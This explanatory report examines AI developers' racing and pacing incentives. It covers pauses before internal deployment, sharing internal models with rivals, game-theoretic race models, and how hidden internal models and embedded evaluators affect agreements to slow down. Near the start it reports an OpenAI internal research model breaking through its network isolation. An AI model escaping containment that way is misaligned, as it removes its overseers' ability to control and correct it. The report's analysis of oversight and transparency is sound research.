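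Both organisations propose earlier checks. METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before most staff can use a model, forecast what planned models will be able to do, and protect employees who report problems. Apollo Research wants companies to limit internal access to those who need it, create a board to oversee internal use, share key facts with government agencies, and plan with those agencies for emergencies. Companies would have to do much of this when they most want to start using the new model.

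### Waiting before internal use

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the pause in November along with new safety rules. OpenAI now requires its training environments for frontier models to be cut off from the internet, and it assesses safety risks at several stages of development.

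On 30 November, Anthropic announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at building later ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. During those two weeks, it can still use the model for safety tests and alignment research once it considers internal use safe. *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA* describes the measure as voluntary and experimental. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and the training of its next one.

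The 14-day wait will slow research only slightly in ordinary times, when the new model is not much better than the old one, which researchers can keep using. Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as unassisted research, and the new one makes it twice as fast. In 14 days, Anthropic would do the equivalent of 25.2 days of unassisted research instead of 28, a loss of less than three days. But if the new model were a dangerous leap that made research ten times as fast, and the old one made it only twice as fast, Anthropic would lose the equivalent of 112 days of unassisted research.

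A waiting period also limits how often AI can improve itself. If each generation must help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow about four to six. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October. If each of those models advanced the frontier, the longer wait might already slow the company down.

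Amodei wants a law to impose the longer wait on models that represent a significant leap. An authority could extend the wait, with narrow exceptions for safety work. Those exceptions would be hard to police because better methods for finding a model's mistakes can also help a company train a more capable model.

Existing law requires much less. In 2025, Apollo Research reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. It found that most used "deploy" in a way that could cover more than public release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. But when a law only might cover internal use, companies have no clear instructions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed later that year, is more direct. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and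 to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. They don't need the state's permission before they start using a model.

The Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. Scripps News reports that in November Amodei called for more than self-policing, including stronger requirements for assessing the risks of internal models and mandatory tests by government agencies or outside organisations.

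### Sharing internal models with rivals

A proposal called internal model transparency would require a company to offer a model to researchers at other labs once it began using that model internally. This would change the company's incentive to keep the model to itself.

Suppose Alder's new model makes research twice as fast, while Birch's makes it 1.5 times as fast. Each year, Alder gains the equivalent of half a year of unassisted research on Birch. If Birch could use Alder's model, both would work at double speed, and Alder would gain no lead from its better model. Each company would then have a reason to let the other pay to develop the next model, so both might invest less in automating research. Shared access would also make it harder for one company to be the only one with the most powerful AI, and rivals' safety teams could look for faults that the developer had missed.

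In the short term, the rule would probably speed up AI research as a whole, because Birch would immediately go from 1.5 to 2. Companies would also keep building models that write good code, which help to automate AI research, because those models sell well.

Alder would have a strong incentive to make sharing useless. It could give Birch a weaker version, answer its requests slowly or charge a price nobody would pay. A regulator would need to check that both companies were using the same model, and decide on a fair price and whose chips should run the model. It would also have to define internal use, because a company already runs a model many times while training and testing it.

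Sharing also creates risks. Birch could train its models on the answers from Alder's, and so copy more than the rule was meant to allow. Each additional company with access would also give more employees the chance to misuse the model, possibly before anyone had tested it properly. Limiting access to a few trusted companies would reduce this danger, but it would protect those companies from new competitors.

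An American rule would not bind Chinese developers, who could keep automating their research in secret. Supporters hope that China would join an agreement, since companies that are behind gain most from sharing. They also argue that inspectors could verify such an agreement more easily than a limit on computing, because inspectors would only need to compare the shared model with the one researchers use. That comparison works only for models the company has disclosed, and a company that wanted to cheat would not disclose its best model.

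## How nearness to the end of a race affects caution

If AI comes to do most AI research, one company could pull so far ahead that no other can catch up. Several researchers have modelled this as a race with a finish line. In their models, a developer's caution depends both on how close the end is and on how close its rivals are.

### A rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster equally bad for every team.

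How much a team will risk depends on how bad it thinks losing to a rival would be, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. In their model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that Alder has a capability of 0.9 and Birch 0.6, that both know this, and that enmity is 1. If Alder chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.4. Birch could beat that with a safety level just below 0.2, and would do so, because a nearly one-in-five chance of success is better than losing. Alder therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3. This raises its score to 0.6, which Birch can match only by taking no precautions, and that would guarantee a disaster. Alder wins, with a 70% chance of causing a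 disaster.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If Alder's lead were only 0.05, the chance of disaster would be 95%. With its original lead but an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, Alder could stay ahead at a safety level of 0.6. Each team chooses only once, so the model doesn't include time pressure, and the danger comes entirely from how close the rival is.

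Knowing the rival's position can therefore make things worse. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams, whose capabilities are drawn at random between zero and a maximum:

| Maximum capability and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

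A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams' capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if the other team is close behind. Ignorance is always safest in the model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability and enmity are both low, as in the second row, so the paper's summary that more knowledge means more danger is too simple.

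This result is about knowing how capable a rival is, so it is not an argument against inspectors who check how careful a rival is being. Such inspectors can help in a trust dilemma. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

Sharing the prize would reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a pledge by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits. If the winner gave half to causes that the companies disliked only a fifth as much as a disaster, an enmity of 1 would fall to about 0.56, and Alder's safety level would rise from 0.3 to 0.54.

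### A finish close ahead

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two players over a number of rounds. A careless player moves faster, by a factor of 1.5 in the main examples, and so takes a larger share of each round's income. A careful player also has to pay for its precautions. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a careless winner may lose everything in a disaster.

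The model is evolutionary, meaning players tend to copy others who earn more. Some players are always careful, some are always careless, and others start carefully and then repeat their rival's last move, which punishes carelessness and rewards caution.

In a short race, only the prize matters. Two careful players do better than two careless ones if the risk of disaster is above 33%, but carelessness keeps spreading until the risk reaches 78%. A careless player wins the whole prize against a careful one and half of it against another careless one, and gets it 1.5 times as fast. Before counting the risk, that is worth a total of 2.25 prizes across the two opponents. A careful player gets half a prize against another careful player and nothing against a careless one. A 78% chance of losing everything reduces the careless player's total to the same half prize.

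A careful player gains nothing here by becoming careless in response to a careless rival. By the time it responds, the rival is half a step ahead. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival keeps its lead and wins the prize.

A player who starts out careful and then copies a careless rival loses the prize in a long race too, but the prize matters much less there. A prize of 10,000 is worth 100 per round over 100 rounds but only 0.01 per round over a million, while the market is worth 4 per round in both cases. In the first round, the careless player earns 2.4 and the careful one 0.6. After that, both are careless and earn 2 each, so the player who was careless first faces the risk of disaster without gaining any further advantage over its rival.

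In a very long race with these numbers and no monitoring, two careful players do better than two careless ones if the risk is above 50%. Players who are careful with everyone prevail over careless ones only if the risk is above 64%. For players who reciprocate, the formula used by Han and colleagues gives a threshold of only 25%, but it leaves out the risk these players run when they become careless in response. If they faced the same risk as their rivals, their threshold would be 50%, the same level above which two careful players do better than two careless ones. With this correction, reciprocity looks weaker but still works much better in a long race than in a short one.

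Han and colleagues found the same contrast in their simulations. When the risk of disaster was 75%, careless players made up 81% of the population in races of 100 rounds and 13% to 20% in races of a million rounds.

Han and colleagues therefore warn that advertising AGI as imminent could speed up the race and reduce caution. In a later article for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) argued that the races due to end soonest would be the most important to regulate. They also opposed applying one rule to every race, because in some of their cases the risk is low enough for speed to benefit everyone.

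Nobody in a real race knows how many rounds are left. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a race in which two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round.

Suppose two countries each earn 3 per round if both keep to the normal pace and 2 if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone earns 4. AGI is worth 100 to the country that builds it first and 20 to the other. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a 30% chance of being first. If either accelerates, both lose 6 when AGI arrives. Each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does.

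If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping to the normal pace is worth 87 to a country and accelerating is worth about 75. If the chance is 50%, keeping to the normal pace is worth 63 and accelerating is worth 65. When the chance is above about 40%, the threat of retaliation no longer deters a country from accelerating, because the race will probably end before the other country can retaliate for long.

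If everyone knows when a race will end, an agreement to hold back may break down well before then. Suppose both countries knew that they would accelerate in round ten whatever happened before. Neither could then deter the other from accelerating in round nine by threatening to accelerate in round ten. Both would accelerate in round nine too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. Uncertainty about the end date can therefore help sustain an agreement. Abraham and colleagues leave to future work the case where the chance of the race ending changes over time.

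### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and repeatedly chose between safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, and unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5. Each round paid from 0.6 to 2.4, the same amounts as in the example from Han and colleagues' model.

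The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared them. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

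The temptation in this game is easiest to see in a race that lasts nine rounds. These are a player's expected earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

Constant unsafe play is ruinous for both players when the maximum risk is high. But a single unsafe move is enough to break a tie, and in this example it adds at most 10 percentage points of risk. A rival who notices in time can catch up by making an unsafe move too. If the race ends before the rival responds, the player who moved unsafely keeps the prize.

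Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. This may be partly because the large reward for one unsafe move barely depends on the maximum risk.

The rival's last move mattered more. When the race was level and a player had just made a safe move, the odds that the player's next move would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one.

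The evidence that falling behind makes people careless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, the odds of an unsafe move fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. For players who had just moved unsafely against a safe rival, the estimated odds rose slightly with a larger lead. Unsafe moves also create leads, so it's hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put a player there. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they say the results do not establish causes.

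The study also compared the players with an evolutionary model. At its main setting, the model predicted unsafe moves about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time as the maximum risk rose. Real players' behaviour changed less sharply, and the model matched it best when it allowed for a lot of randomness.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with seven language models in August. Each model supplied 60 sequences of moves from two-player races. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

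Behaviour differed even where averages were similar. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the people but only two in Claude Opus 5's play. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, whereas the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano did.

GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, so unsafe play did not rise steadily as the group grew. Because the payments also changed with the number of players, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

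Describing a company's executive as more willing to take risks raised the rate of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the language model. People's attitudes to risk, measured before the game, were almost unrelated to how they played. The language models were largely following a description in their instructions, so their choices are poor evidence of how a company under competitive pressure would behave.

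It is also unclear how well the seven models could follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model that was not one of the seven, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. A model can therefore make a legal and sensible-looking move without being able to work out who is winning.

### From players to companies

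The human experiment is evidence that people who do not especially like risk may still take risks when a rival does. Companies could plausibly do the same, because their managers also watch their rivals.

The experiment could not show whether people become less careful as the end of a race approaches. From the fifth round on, each round had the same 20% chance of being the last, so players never got closer to a known finish. To test this, researchers would have to vary the number of rounds left or raise the chance of ending as the race went on.

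A careless player could lose only their own earnings, while a careless AI developer can harm people who never chose to take the risk. Companies can also talk to each other, sign contracts and answer to regulators. They have to guess at things the players could see, such as a rival's exact progress and how many risks it has taken. The results are better evidence of how carelessness can spread than of how common it is among companies.

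### How a leader's best choices change

A company with a secure lead can behave differently from either player in a close race. Suppose a company called Alder expects that within a year it will build AI that could transform society, and that it has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. Suppose also, generously, that Alder wants a good outcome for everyone.

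Until Alder can trust its AI, the best use of its lead is to make the AI safer and prevent its theft. Alder should also try to reduce the pressure from Birch, perhaps through a merger or by letting Birch own part of Alder. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, either would reduce enmity, because Birch would gain something if Alder won. Alder could also tell Birch about faults that had nearly caused accidents while withholding anything that would help Birch build a dangerous system faster, though in practice information that helps prevent accidents often speeds up development too.

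Once Alder has good reason to trust its AI, waiting is no longer clearly the cautious choice, because the greater danger may come from a less careful company. Alder could draw customers and money away from riskier systems by selling its safe AI widely. It could also use the AI for safety research and to build safer successors before a careless rival catches up. If the danger of uncontrolled AI later became small, the main worry would be people using AI to seize power, and Alder's priority would be to make sure that many people benefited from AI.

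The hardest case is when Birch is about to deploy a dangerous system and Alder's AI is still not safe either. Alder could ask governments to step in. It might also be tempted to deploy first, reasoning that its own system is less dangerous. Deploying first should be a last resort, because a company is likely to overestimate how much better off the world would be if it won.

The same bias could affect the earlier decision about when the AI is safe enough to trust. A shrinking lead gives Alder a stronger motive to believe that its safety work is finished, but no evidence that it is. An outside judge with no stake in the race would be most useful at that point.

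### Is there a finish line?

Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as a single event that ends the game. This makes sense if the first company to build it gains a lead that nobody can overcome.

The AI market has not looked like that so far, because the leading developer has kept changing. Abraham and colleagues accept that AGI might never arrive, and that a follower might gain more than the leader by learning from the leader's work. They also distinguish building the most advanced AI from getting people to use it, so a country could succeed at only one of these. They suggest that the United States may concentrate more on building and China on adoption.

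Without a final prize, developers would be in a situation closer to the long race, in which careful companies can respond to careless ones. Spreading the prize over many smaller wins would not be enough, because in the model of Han and colleagues a player who falls half a step behind never catches up, so the careless player would win every smaller prize too. Matching a rival's caution or carelessness works better if companies can regain lost ground than if the intelligence feedback loop keeps widening the leader's advantage.

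Companies may also race towards a finish line that does not exist. *To Regulate or Not*, a later paper on the same kind of race, points out that believing in a race can make its consequences real. Abraham and colleagues give the example of Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

Companies that believe AGI is near could also become more careful, if they conclude that a disaster is near too. Han and colleagues assume the same risk of disaster in long and short races. If companies came to think that the risk was above 78%, careful players would prevail even in the model's short race, much as a high hazard favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An announcement that AGI is close could therefore make companies more or less careful, depending on whether it raises their fear of losing control more than their hopes of winning.

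## Racing or pacing when rivals cannot see internal models

A developer willing to slow down wants to know whether its rival has slowed down too, but it cannot easily tell while the rival's newest model is still inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, published a model of this problem in September 2026. In it, two developers run a race with no finish line. They earn profits continuously, can change speed at any moment, and lose all future profits if a disaster happens.

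### Speed, safety and a shared hazard

Alder and Birch each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Capability is speed accumulated over time, so a developer that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability. A developer that pauses keeps its capability and can start again later.

Safety, which includes things like alignment research and institutional preparation, also advances, at a constant speed *g* below 1. No disaster can happen while both developers are at or below the safety level. Once the more capable one passes it, a disaster can happen and permanently end both developers' profits. Only the leader's capability creates this hazard. The hazard may grow as the leader moves further beyond the safety level, but the arithmetic is simplest if it stays constant.

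A developer's rate of profit is exp(*a* × its own capability − *b* × its rival's capability). Because *a* is larger than *b*, both developers earn more when they advance by the same amount.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | speed of safety, where racing is 1 | 0.5 |
| *a* | effect of a developer's own capability on its profit | 2 |
| *b* | effect of the rival's capability on its profit | 1 |
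| *r* | discount rate: how fast future profits lose value | 3 |
| *h* | hazard while the leader is above the safety level | 0.3, 0.8 or 1.2 |
| *T* | deployment lag | varies |

The first four values come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. The calculations below apply the paper's formulas to these values and to three hazards that are also illustrative, and none of them describes a real company.

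### What the leader and the follower do

Under the racing strategy, a developer goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on where it stands:

- Two developers that are level race until they reach the safety level and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race.
- A developer that is behind races until it draws level.
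- A developer that is ahead either races on or lets its rival catch up, whichever is worth more. To let the rival catch up, it moves with the safety level, or pauses if it is above that level.

The follower races even under this strategy of restraint, because the follower creates no risk here and a slow follower would make waiting less attractive to the leader.

### Three levels of hazard

If both developers pace, each developer's profits grow at the rate *g*(*a* − *b*), and its future profits are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) = 0.4, as a multiple of what it would earn in one unit of time at its present rate of profit. If both race from the safety level, profits grow twice as fast but may end at any moment, so they are worth 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*), or 1/(2 + *h*).

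Racing together is worth more than pacing together if *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), which is 0.5 here. Permanent pacing is then impossible, because either developer can get at least the racing payoff by going at full speed. A slower rival would only increase that developer's profits.

The other cutoff concerns a leader whose rival will never slow down. Suppose Alder is ahead and exactly at the safety level. If it paces for a moment instead of racing, it loses capability at the rate 1 − *g* and therefore later profits at the rate (1 − *g*)*a*, but it escapes the hazard for that moment. So it gains by slowing down if *h* is above (1 − *g*)*a*, which is 1 here.

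The cutoffs differ by (1 − *g*)*b*. A developer that slows down recovers that amount only if its rival also slows down, because the rival is then weaker than it would have been.

| Hazard | Chance of disaster in one unit of racing | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.435 | 0.4 | racing |
| 0.8 | 55% | 0.357 | 0.4 | racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 70% | 0.313 | 0.4 | pacing, but not universal racing |

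At a hazard of 0.3, Alder and Birch face no dilemma because both prefer racing together to pacing together. Better monitoring or more trust would therefore not change their behaviour. They race until a disaster occurs, after 3.3 units of time on average. The model includes only profits, although people outside the companies may lose far more than the companies do. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also counted the losses to society. When they don't, the public is in most danger from a moderate hazard that companies find worth accepting.

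A hazard of 0.8 produces a trust dilemma. Suppose Alder is at the safety level with a lead of 0.1. Racing on is worth 0.357 to Alder. Slowing down is worth 0.370 if Birch catches up and then joins it in pacing, but only 0.346 if Birch catches up and keeps racing, so that Alder has to race again. Alder's best choice therefore depends on what it expects Birch to do after catching up.

Alder's choice also depends on the size of its lead. With a lead of more than about 0.17, Alder would keep racing even if it were sure that Birch would pace later, because Birch would take too long to catch up.

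At a hazard of 1.2, a leader at the safety level is better off slowing down, however large its lead and even if its rival never slows down. Universal racing therefore cannot be an equilibrium in the full model.

Even then, the developers must not start pacing too late. Two evenly matched developers facing a hazard of 1.2 will pause only if they are within about 0.09 of the safety level. At a hazard of 0.8, the limit is about 0.05. Beyond that limit, they would lose more than they would gain by waiting for safety, so they race, although both would have preferred to pace from the beginning. An agreement that would have worked last year might fail this year because capability has moved further ahead of safety.

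Developers' public statements fit the middle case best. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper from July, quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. Asked in January whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. These answers don't commit either executive to anything, though, and one who intended to race might say the same.

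The same three regions appear in a quite different model. Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria of their experimental race for players who are either always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum risk of a setback is below 51.5%, only unsafe play is an equilibrium. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, both are, and above 92.1%, only safe play is. Maximum risks of 60% and 90% both lie in the middle region, which may help explain why their participants were not clearly safer at 90%. But real players could also respond to each other's moves, which this calculation does not include.

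Developers who took the whole history of the race into account could behave in ways the regions do not cover. Fudenberg and Koh prove that perpetual racing is the only possible outcome when the hazard is low and developers are impatient enough. In the example, this would require *r* + *h* to exceed 5, but it is 3.3. Their theorem therefore does not rule out more complicated arrangements at a hazard of 0.3, although permanent pacing is impossible there. For some very patient developers, taking turns to race is even more profitable than pacing.

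### When the rival's newest model is hidden

So far, each developer has seen immediately how capable its rival is. Now suppose that each developer keeps every new model internal for a time *T*, the deployment lag, before releasing it. Until release, the model earns nothing, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival.

Alder and Birch agree to pace, and each will race forever once it sees that the other has sped up. This threat is credible at a hazard of 0.8, because racing is the best reply to a rival that always races. But Alder can now speed up in secret. Until time *T*, Birch sees only models that Alder built before it sped up. When Birch notices and starts racing, Alder is (1 − *g*)*T* ahead, and it stays ahead because both then go at full speed.

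The value of this plan follows from two simpler cases. If Birch never noticed, Alder's profits would grow at the rate *a* − *gb* = 1.5 and face the hazard of 0.8. They would be worth 1/(3 − 1.5 + 0.8) = 0.4348. If Birch noticed at once, they would be worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.8) = 0.3571. Discovery therefore costs Alder 0.0776, but a later discovery counts for less, and secret racing is worth

0.4348 − 0.0776 exp(−2.3*T*).

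Pacing is worth 0.4, so Alder keeps to the agreement only if *T* is at most about 0.35. With a lag of 0.5, secret racing is worth 0.410, so Alder and Birch would each now cheat even if they trusted each other completely, though both would still prefer pacing to an open race. A long enough lag therefore turns a trust dilemma into something much like a prisoner's dilemma.

The longest lag that pacing can survive rises quickly with the hazard:

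| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any |

Patience also helps sustain pacing. If the discount rate were 1.5 instead of 3, pacing at a hazard of 0.8 could be sustained with a lag of up to about 0.82, because Alder would care more about the long race that follows discovery.

### Why the lag stops mattering

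At a hazard of 1.2, Alder would not cheat even if Birch could never find out. Racing against a rival that paces adds (1 − *g*)*a* = 1 to the growth rate of Alder's profits but brings a hazard of 1.2. Permanent secret racing would be worth 1/(3 − 1.5 + 1.2) = 0.370, less than the 0.4 from pacing. Each developer can pace whatever the other does, so neither threats nor inspections are needed.

A severe hazard makes pacing safe from secret cheating, but it does not guarantee that the developers will pace, because each must also expect the other to. If Alder and Birch are level and each is certain that the other will race, neither can remove the hazard by slowing down alone, because the other will still be above the safety level. For the version with a lag, Fudenberg and Koh test only whether a developer would gain by changing its plan from the start. By that weaker test, racing together is an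 equilibrium at every lag and every hazard.

### Can the cutoff be turned into months?

METR found that Anthropic's oldest unreleased model had been inside the company for three to four months. That period cannot be meaningfully compared with the example's 0.35, because no length for the example's unit of time makes all its numbers realistic.

If one unit is a year, the longest lag is about four months, and profits grow 2.7-fold a year when both developers race, which is not absurd for AI companies. But a discount rate of 3 means that the companies value a profit due in a year at only 5% of the same profit earned today. If they instead discount the future at a more ordinary 10% a year, one unit is 30 years. The longest lag is then more than ten years, and joint racing raises profits by only about 3% a year.

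The direction of the result is more useful than the number. When the hazard is in the middle range, anything that lets rivals see internal progress sooner makes pacing easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR who follow a developer's research from inside. If an evaluator's regular reports shortened the effective lag from 0.5 to 0.1, the value of secret racing would fall from 0.410 to 0.373, which is low enough to sustain pacing.

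Such an evaluator would not have to publish how a model works, because Birch only needs to know whether Alder has exceeded the agreed speed. A short report on that could leave out the kind of detail that Anthropic removed from METR's findings. But Birch would have to trust the evaluator's judgement without seeing the evidence for it.

### What the lag leaves out

In the model, a new system creates no risk until its developer releases it, but METR and Apollo Research argue that powerful systems can create risk before release. If the hazard began as soon as Alder's internal model passed the safety level, Alder would face it for the whole lag before earning anything extra. At a hazard of 0.8, this would multiply the value of permanent secret racing by at most exp(−0.8*T*). That value would then never exceed 0.357, however long the lag, so permanent secret racing would never beat pacing. This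 variation makes secrecy look less attractive, but it is rough because it does not test shorter bursts of cheating.

The intelligence feedback loop has the opposite effect. Greater capability never speeds up further progress here, and no developer can exceed speed 1. If Alder could use its hidden model to speed up its own research, a short lag might give it a far larger lead than (1 − *g*)*T*.

Alder's lead also lasts forever once both are racing, whereas real followers can learn a lot by studying a released model. If Birch could catch up completely as soon as it saw Alder's secret work, permanent secret racing would be worthwhile only with a lag longer than about 0.73, roughly twice the original limit.

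Finally, every developer has the same lag and cannot change it. A company that planned to cheat would choose how long to hide its models. It would have to weigh a larger lead against lost sales, and those losses would limit secrecy to some extent.

### Why knowledge of rivals can also raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about transparency, because in the race they model, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Both results follow from their assumptions, which differ in at least three important ways.

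Teams in the older model choose their precautions only once, so none can respond to what another does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, transparency helps because it makes a response possible. If the lag grows without limit, that possibility disappears, and pacing at a hazard of 0.8 collapses in their model too.

The models also differ in what a rival can learn from a developer's capability. Armstrong and colleagues draw capability at random, so it reflects a team's skill or luck, not its caution. Alder and Birch start with equal capability, and each then gains capability only through the speed it chooses, so Birch can tell from Alder's capability whether Alder has kept its promise. A real developer's capability also depends on skill, money and luck, so a rival that sees a strong model cannot be sure that its maker broke an agreement.

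The size of the reward for a small lead also matters. In the older model, the team with the higher score wins everything, however narrow its lead, while in the newer one a small lead brings only slightly higher profits.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, examined this last difference separately. They kept most of the original model but replaced the teams with two states and gave the lower-scoring state some chance of winning. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the higher-scoring state's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the original model, where that state always wins.

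When capabilities are public knowledge, states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut their precautions sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high, meaning that a narrow lead decides who wins. This holds even when states cannot respond to a rival's choices.

They also cite the atomic bomb as an example of the danger of ignorance. American scientists rushed to build it partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

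How AI developers behave depends heavily on what an outsider reveals about them and when. A ranking that shows two companies nearly level just before a decisive breakthrough could frighten both into cutting corners. Regular evidence that both are keeping to an agreed speed should make them less likely to do so, provided it arrives while there is still time to respond.

### When faster news backfires

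Transparency can do harm even when developers are able to respond, if they distrust each other enough. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study developers that cannot restart once they stop. Each learns after a random delay that its rival has stopped, and each suspects that the rival may be a type that will never stop.

The developers could end this race by stopping together at an agreed time, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news of whether a rival has stopped helps the one that goes first, because a willing rival will respond sooner. But it makes stopping together harder, because a developer that can get proof quickly loses little by racing on until it knows its rival has stopped. Each then waits for the other, much as companies in the two-period model may wait for a rival to test the market.

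In one example, each developer thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. The two can still stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, and one can risk stopping first if it takes less than about 0.56. Between those values, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. An inspector who cut the average delay from 3 units to 1 would therefore make matters worse.

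This danger seems to arise only under severe distrust. With the same numbers, better monitoring never removes every way of stopping if each developer thinks there is at least a 12% chance that the other is willing to stop. Pacing also requires less trust than a permanent halt. A developer that stops forever while its rival races on has made a terrible mistake, whereas one that has only slowed down can speed up again.

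### More than two developers

The September results cover two firms. The July paper shows that one of its arguments extends to any number of firms, as long as each firm sees immediately when another stops and knows that the others are rational. Each firm can then count on the rest to stop in turn. Nobody has shown that pacing with hidden models extends as easily to more than two firms.

Mutual trust is harder with more rivals, because a single developer that races past the safety level brings the hazard back for everyone. If Alder thinks each rival is 90% likely to keep pacing, and that their decisions are independent, it can be 90% sure that one rival will keep pacing but only 66% sure that all four of four rivals will.

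A follower may also add more risk than the model assumes. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which a second firm close to the frontier adds almost as much risk as the leader. They conjecture that the first firm to stop would then reduce the hazard for the others and might encourage them to race longer.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, the follower does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader if the competitors are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. Fudenberg and Koh's follower, by contrast, races because its progress is free of risk. A company that uses its models while it is behind and has weak safeguards fits neither description well. If many followers were like this, an agreement that let every follower race would be dangerous.

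### Who pays for safety research?

Safety in the September model advances at speed *g* whatever the developers do. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.3 would be enough for pacing to be an equilibrium.

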